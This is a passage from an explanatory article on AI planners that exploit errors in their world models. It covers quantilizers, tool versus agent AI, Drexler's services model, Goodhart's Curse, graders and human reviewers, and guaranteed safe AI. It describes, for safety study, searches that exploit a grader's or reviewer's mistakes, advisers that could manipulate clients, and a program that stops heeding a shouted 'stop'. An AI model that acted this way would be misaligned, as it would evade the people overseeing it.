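Unlike the search in the earlier table, a quantilizer does not get worse as it examines more plans, because the share q stays the same. More samples only make its estimate of the top fraction more accurate. But someone has to choose q, and the best value depends on how common plans that exploit the model's errors are. A cautious choice gives up part of the possible gain. A quantilizer also cannot use a plan that the trusted distribution leaves out, however good that plan is.

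The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If a tenth of the recorded plans already exploit a model error and the model rates them highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose only those plans. Carey proves that if the hidden part of the reward can be unbounded in both directions, plain imitation has a guarantee but quantilizers do not.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. One was a pinball game in which a program can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the wrong reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it in each. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Pinball was the only task that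 met the conditions of the guarantee. It also had the fewest demonstrations, 380, so the top 1 per cent contained about four.

The dynamics in these tasks were correct, but the reward was wrong. Carey notes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently had the same idea in 2017 for planning with learned world models, but did not analyse in much detail why it worked. In their setting, the predicted return takes the place of the wrong reward.

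A program that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the trusted distribution would, which in practice gives no protection. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but the program then has to commit to a plan before seeing the result of its first action.

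## Whether a system that only returns plans is made dangerous by this, 2012 to 2026

Another precaution is to have the planner only print its plan, so that people can inspect it before anyone carries it out. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that very capable AI could work this way. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he made this argument, is a critique of the organization that later became MIRI.

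### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following it. He called such software a tool, and software that acts on its own results an agent. In outline, the two differ only in their second step:

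```
1. Find the plan with the highest predicted score, given the data.
2. Tool:  show the plan, its likely results and other good plans.
   Agent: carry out the plan.
```

Some people had objected that a tool would have to act in the world to collect data. Karnofsky answered that the tool could take its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, suggest what to collect and explain why.

He conceded that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. Model exploitation happens in step 1, which the tool and the agent share. In the truck domain with the missing delete effect, a tool would display the three-step delivery plan, while an agent would start carrying it out. People could notice the mistake in the displayed plan, so the value of a tool depends on how often they would.

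Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that the proposal contains four parts nobody had explained how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find good plans without trying every plan, and one to explain the result. An agent also needs the first three, so removing the ability to act leaves most of the difficult work still to be done.

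Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but many plans can't be tested on a small scale first.

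One could require plans that people understand and accept, but the search would then look for plans that win acceptance. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. This can happen only if the program scores its answer by what people do after reading it, which Karnofsky's tool would not do.

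The two also disagreed about whether people would keep the review step. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that computers reallocate memory, and cars adjust their fuel mix, without asking anyone, because asking is more trouble than it is worth. A system administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that he usually starts by writing a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. But a planner that has handled routine requests well may still return a bad plan the next time, as may one whose domain model has passed its tests.

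### Advice that people can refuse

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each developed for a bounded task, instead of one agent with its own goals. Planning is one such service. Drexler treats engineering design as the typical case, in which the system discusses what the client wants, generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and presents proposals.

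Drexler's answer to the worry about manipulation depends on what the service optimizes. Suppose a client accepts a piece of advice with probability p, that the result is worth V if the client follows it, and that it is worth nothing otherwise. An adviser that optimizes for results maximizes p × V, and can raise this by making the advice more persuasive. An adviser that optimizes for results on the condition that the client accepts maximizes V alone:

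| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Value if followed | Score for results | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a good plan, described plainly | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| a worse plan, described alarmingly | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |

The first adviser gives the alarming advice and the second gives the plain advice. This removes the incentive to manipulate the client, but V is still a prediction. Drexler himself says that avoiding options that meet the objective perversely depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. The three-step delivery has an excellent predicted value, assuming someone follows it.

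He also suggests that the system offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks. People can then apply knowledge that the model lacks, for instance that one of the roads floods in spring. But the options may all share an error. In the flawed truck domain with a hundred packages, every plan of fewer than 400 steps is false, so a list of the ten shortest plans would contain none that works.

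Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because strategy usually leaves time to think. Under pressure, he writes, a decision maker could scan a list of presumably excellent options and make a quick choice by instinct. A person would still make the decision, but would have little chance of finding a missing precondition. Drexler also proposes using AI systems to examine plans for risks, and monitoring designs once they are in use.

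Drexler doesn't regard the services model as safe in all circumstances. Competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people can misuse even a tool that works safely. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the services model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

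### Goodhart's Curse

A planner can mislead its user without any incentive to do so. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, a program that optimizes a measure U in place of the true value V will tend to find cases where U is higher than V. The program does not have to model V or work against it, because it searches for very high values of U, and many of those are errors.

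The page gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the program's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, but the program has so little information about them that its estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are right on average. Even so, the program picks one of the bad actions about 90 per cent of the time, because one of those five estimates is usually far too high.

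A program could guard against errors in its world model by avoiding actions it is unsure about, as pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning do. *Goodhart's Curse* objects that a wide search will then find actions about which the program is confident but wrong. Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment shows that such cases exist in learned world models, although it did not search for them.

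The same problem can affect a program that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose developers define human values by a formula based on the human brain. While the program has little information about brains, it treats a shout of "stop" as evidence about what people value. Once it has enough information to calculate the formula's answer exactly, the answer is that people should have heroin. The program is now certain of that answer, so shouting no longer changes its estimate, even though the formula is still wrong.

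This has two gaps as a safety argument. According to the page, nobody has written out convincingly when the curse applies, and the page gives a counterexample in which U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, so choosing the highest U is the best way to get a high V. The argument also covers which errors the search finds but not how harmful they are. In the truck domain, the search finds the model's error every time, and the result is a truck standing at site A with a package on board. The system is dangerous only if some of the overrated plans do damage when people carry them out.

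### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps explain what changes when a system only returns a plan. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. Many optimization algorithms work this way, including those that repeatedly alter a candidate solution and test the result. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, must steer by its sensor readings as they arrive, and each turn affects where it can go next.

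Powerful controllers often contain a selection process. A chess program can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses the move by comparing many possible continuations. Demski points out that such a search "can only do as well as its model can tell it", whereas a controller's success depends on what really happens. The planner with the flawed truck domain is perfect as a selection process, because it returns the shortest plan in its model, but as a controller it fails at the third step.

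A system that only returns plans chooses them but leaves others to carry them out, so it can't itself drive a truck into a river. It also can't replan after each action, which can complete the truck's delivery even with the flawed model, unless the driver reports back after each step and asks for a new plan. Nor does it get new data when someone follows a plan, so an error in a learned model remains unless people record what happened and give the system that data.

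Demski did not consider the distinction between selection and control settled. He tried to define it by the quality of the feedback, by whether choices affect later choices, and by whether only the end result counts, but none of these fully satisfied him. Evolution, for instance, seemed to him to be clearly a selection process, although it runs in the real world and not in a model. He suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

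### Searching for the highest rating

The search can exploit the reviewer's errors as well as the world model's. Suppose developers train one program, the grader, to predict how good a plan is, and build another to find the plans that the grader rates highest. The second program will look for any highly rated plan, including those the grader misjudges. Some alignment researchers argue that this design works against itself, because the developers have to protect the grader from a search they set up. A smarter grader doesn't end the conflict, since it would have to correctly judge every plan the search can reach.

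These researchers accept the use of planning and ratings. Someone who thinks of four ways to get to work and takes the one that seems best is using a rating to choose, but isn't searching every conceivable route for the one that would seem best. The researchers favour AI systems that work more like this, aiming at the result itself and leaving large parts of the space of plans unexplored. They also accept that searching for the highest rating is fairly safe when there is little to exploit, for instance if people have approved every plan on a short list in advance.

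One reply is that developers sometimes have no alternative to having a program optimize a learned estimate of success, because there is no good behaviour to copy and the program can't learn from millions of real attempts. Another reply is that aiming at the result doesn't correct a false belief about how to achieve it. A program that aimed at delivering the package, with no grader involved, would still choose the three-step plan if its model showed the truck in two places at once.

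The earlier experiments support both sides. On Metaworld, averaging recorded demonstrations worked better than letting the world model choose among them, while on PushT a wider search greatly raised the success rate of a single plan. Not searching for the highest-scoring plan therefore lowers the success rate when the score is good enough, and someone has to test whether it is.

### What a reviewer needs to know

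The truck examples include three ways for a plan to go wrong. The three-step delivery fails because one step is impossible, the unsealed drum reaches the depot but spills solvent on the way, and the manager's goal leaves the package in a truck at site A. Reading the plan, simulating it and carrying it out one step at a time catch these under different conditions:

| Plan | A person reads it | A simulator runs it | People carry it out step by step |
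|---|---|---|---|
| three-step delivery | caught if the reader keeps track of the truck | caught if the simulator moves the truck correctly | caught after the first drive, with no harm done |
| unsealed drum | caught if the reader knows that drums need sealing | caught if the simulator includes spills | caught only if someone looks for solvent, after some has spilt |
| package left in the truck | caught if the reader knows what the manager wanted | the simulation ends with the stated goal reached | caught when the truck doesn't come back |

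The impossible step is the easiest to find, even in a long plan. In the flawed domain, a shortest plan for a hundred packages has 300 steps, and none of its drives ends at the depot. A reader would need to remember only where the last drive ended to see the mistake at the first unloading.

The unsealed drum is harder to catch because nothing in the plan looks wrong. It has the same four steps as the correct plan for delivering a harmless package, but it is missing a fifth. However long they study the plan, readers won't notice the omission unless they know what is in the drum and how people handle solvent.

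When the goal is wrong, a review of the plan is most useful if the reviewer didn't write the goal. A manager who still assumes that a loaded truck comes home may approve the plan "drive to A, load P". A driver who asks what happens after loading would uncover the problem.

Each of these checks has to add information that the model or the goal lacked, as the separate requirements did in the Remote Agent tests. A simulator generated from the planner's own domain model adds none, and a human reviewer who learned about the system from the model's documentation may add very little.

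Suppose one plan in a hundred has a hidden fault and reviewers miss one fault in ten. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's, one plan in a thousand is faulty and passes review. If the reviewers miss the same faults as the model, one plan in a hundred is faulty and passes, the same as without a review.

If people reject a plan and ask for another, the planner may return the next plan that exploits the same error. Suppose reviewers catch each false plan with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, and all the plans they see are false. The chance that they have accepted one is 10 per cent after the first plan, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. In effect, repeated requests make the review another stage of the search. Reviewers can avoid this by treating a rejected plan as evidence about the model and correcting the model before they ask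 again.

Developers could use AI systems to review plans that are too complicated for people to check. Supporters expect the reviewers to improve along with the planners, since whatever lets a program devise a new kind of plan should also help a program assess one. But a planner and a reviewer built from the same language model could share an error, as the networks in an ensemble can.

### Guaranteed safe AI

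Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs or numerical guarantees instead of tests and informal review. They note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, and users found ways round its precautions within a day. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
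- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Proving that a system is safe requires a world model because most harm comes from the effects of a program's output. Without one, a verifier can prove that a program never commands a speed above 30 kilometres an hour, for example, but not that nobody gets hurt.

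The guarantee therefore holds relative to the world model. Given the flawed truck domain, a correct verifier would prove that the three-step plan delivers the package. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate, which means including everything that could really happen and perhaps more. This is close to what Aineto and Scala call a complete model. If the model allowed `drive` to end with the truck either gone from D or still at D as well as at its destination, the verifier would have to check both outcomes. It would reject the three-step plan, which fails if the truck has left D, and accept the four-step plan, which works either way.

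They suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. A model that predicts people accurately would be very hard to interpret, so the world model can instead list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. This makes the system more cautious. If a delivery robot's model assumes that any pedestrian might step in front of it at any moment, the only provably safe plan may be to wait until the pavement is empty.

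Overapproximation doesn't help with an effect that nobody thought of. A model with no fact for spilt solvent can't include a spill among its possible outcomes, so the verifier would prove that the plan with the unsealed drum obeys every rule the model can express.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded:

| Level | World model |
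|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can interpret |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification covers every possible world |

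The video models that trained policies for Minecraft and the G1 robot would be at Level 1. For higher levels, one suggestion is to have language models write the world model as a readable program that experts could audit. ALPSBench tested a similar idea on planning domains and found that the most common error in the generated domains was being too permissive. An auditor would have to notice missing preconditions, which is the same difficulty a reader has with the unsealed drum.

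Even a world model based on the laws of physics would have gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give three answers. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

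(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is about 90 per cent if ε is 0.0001 and 37 per cent if ε is 0.001.

The formula's guarantee holds only if ε covers the model's errors on the steps that the policy will take. An error rate measured on recorded behaviour doesn't apply to a policy that a search has chosen using the same model, because the search may have found the one manoeuvre in a thousand that the model gets wrong, and the policy may repeat it at every step.

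Another answer is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans very reliably. If AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is reasonable for deliberate plans that succeed, but accidents don't require an accurate model, and the failures in this literature come from inaccurate ones. Experts also may not be able to audit an accurate model inside an AI system.

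The remaining answer is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Explicit beliefs are easier to check, but the error in the pipeline model was that nobody had written down one of the constraints.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic about any method that optimizes a stated objective. It argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some departure from the intended objective, however well people specify it. Without a mathematical description of these departures, nobody can distinguish the harmless ones from those that strong optimization would turn into failures. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will cause failure.

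The earlier example with one exploiting plan in 1,000 illustrates the problem, because nothing in the model's predictions showed where to stop searching. The condition about a mathematical description matters, though, because the safe horizon is a principled limit of this kind for finite world models. Using it requires knowing the model's largest error, which would be hard to find for anything as complicated as a street.

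*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to address this while the system learns. An agent would learn to predict its environment and also build a simpler symbolic model for a verifier to analyse, with a measured error between the two. The system would detect when the agent's behaviour departed from its specification, estimate by how much, and correct it. The paper sets out a research programme and cites earlier work as evidence that the parts are feasible, including methods that measure the abstraction error and methods that guarantee a policy improves safely, using a model of local dynamics.

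A local model limits how far each new policy can move from behaviour the system has already observed, so the measured error is more relevant to what the system does next. This limit also rules out unfamiliar plans, which might be the ones people most want a planner's help with.
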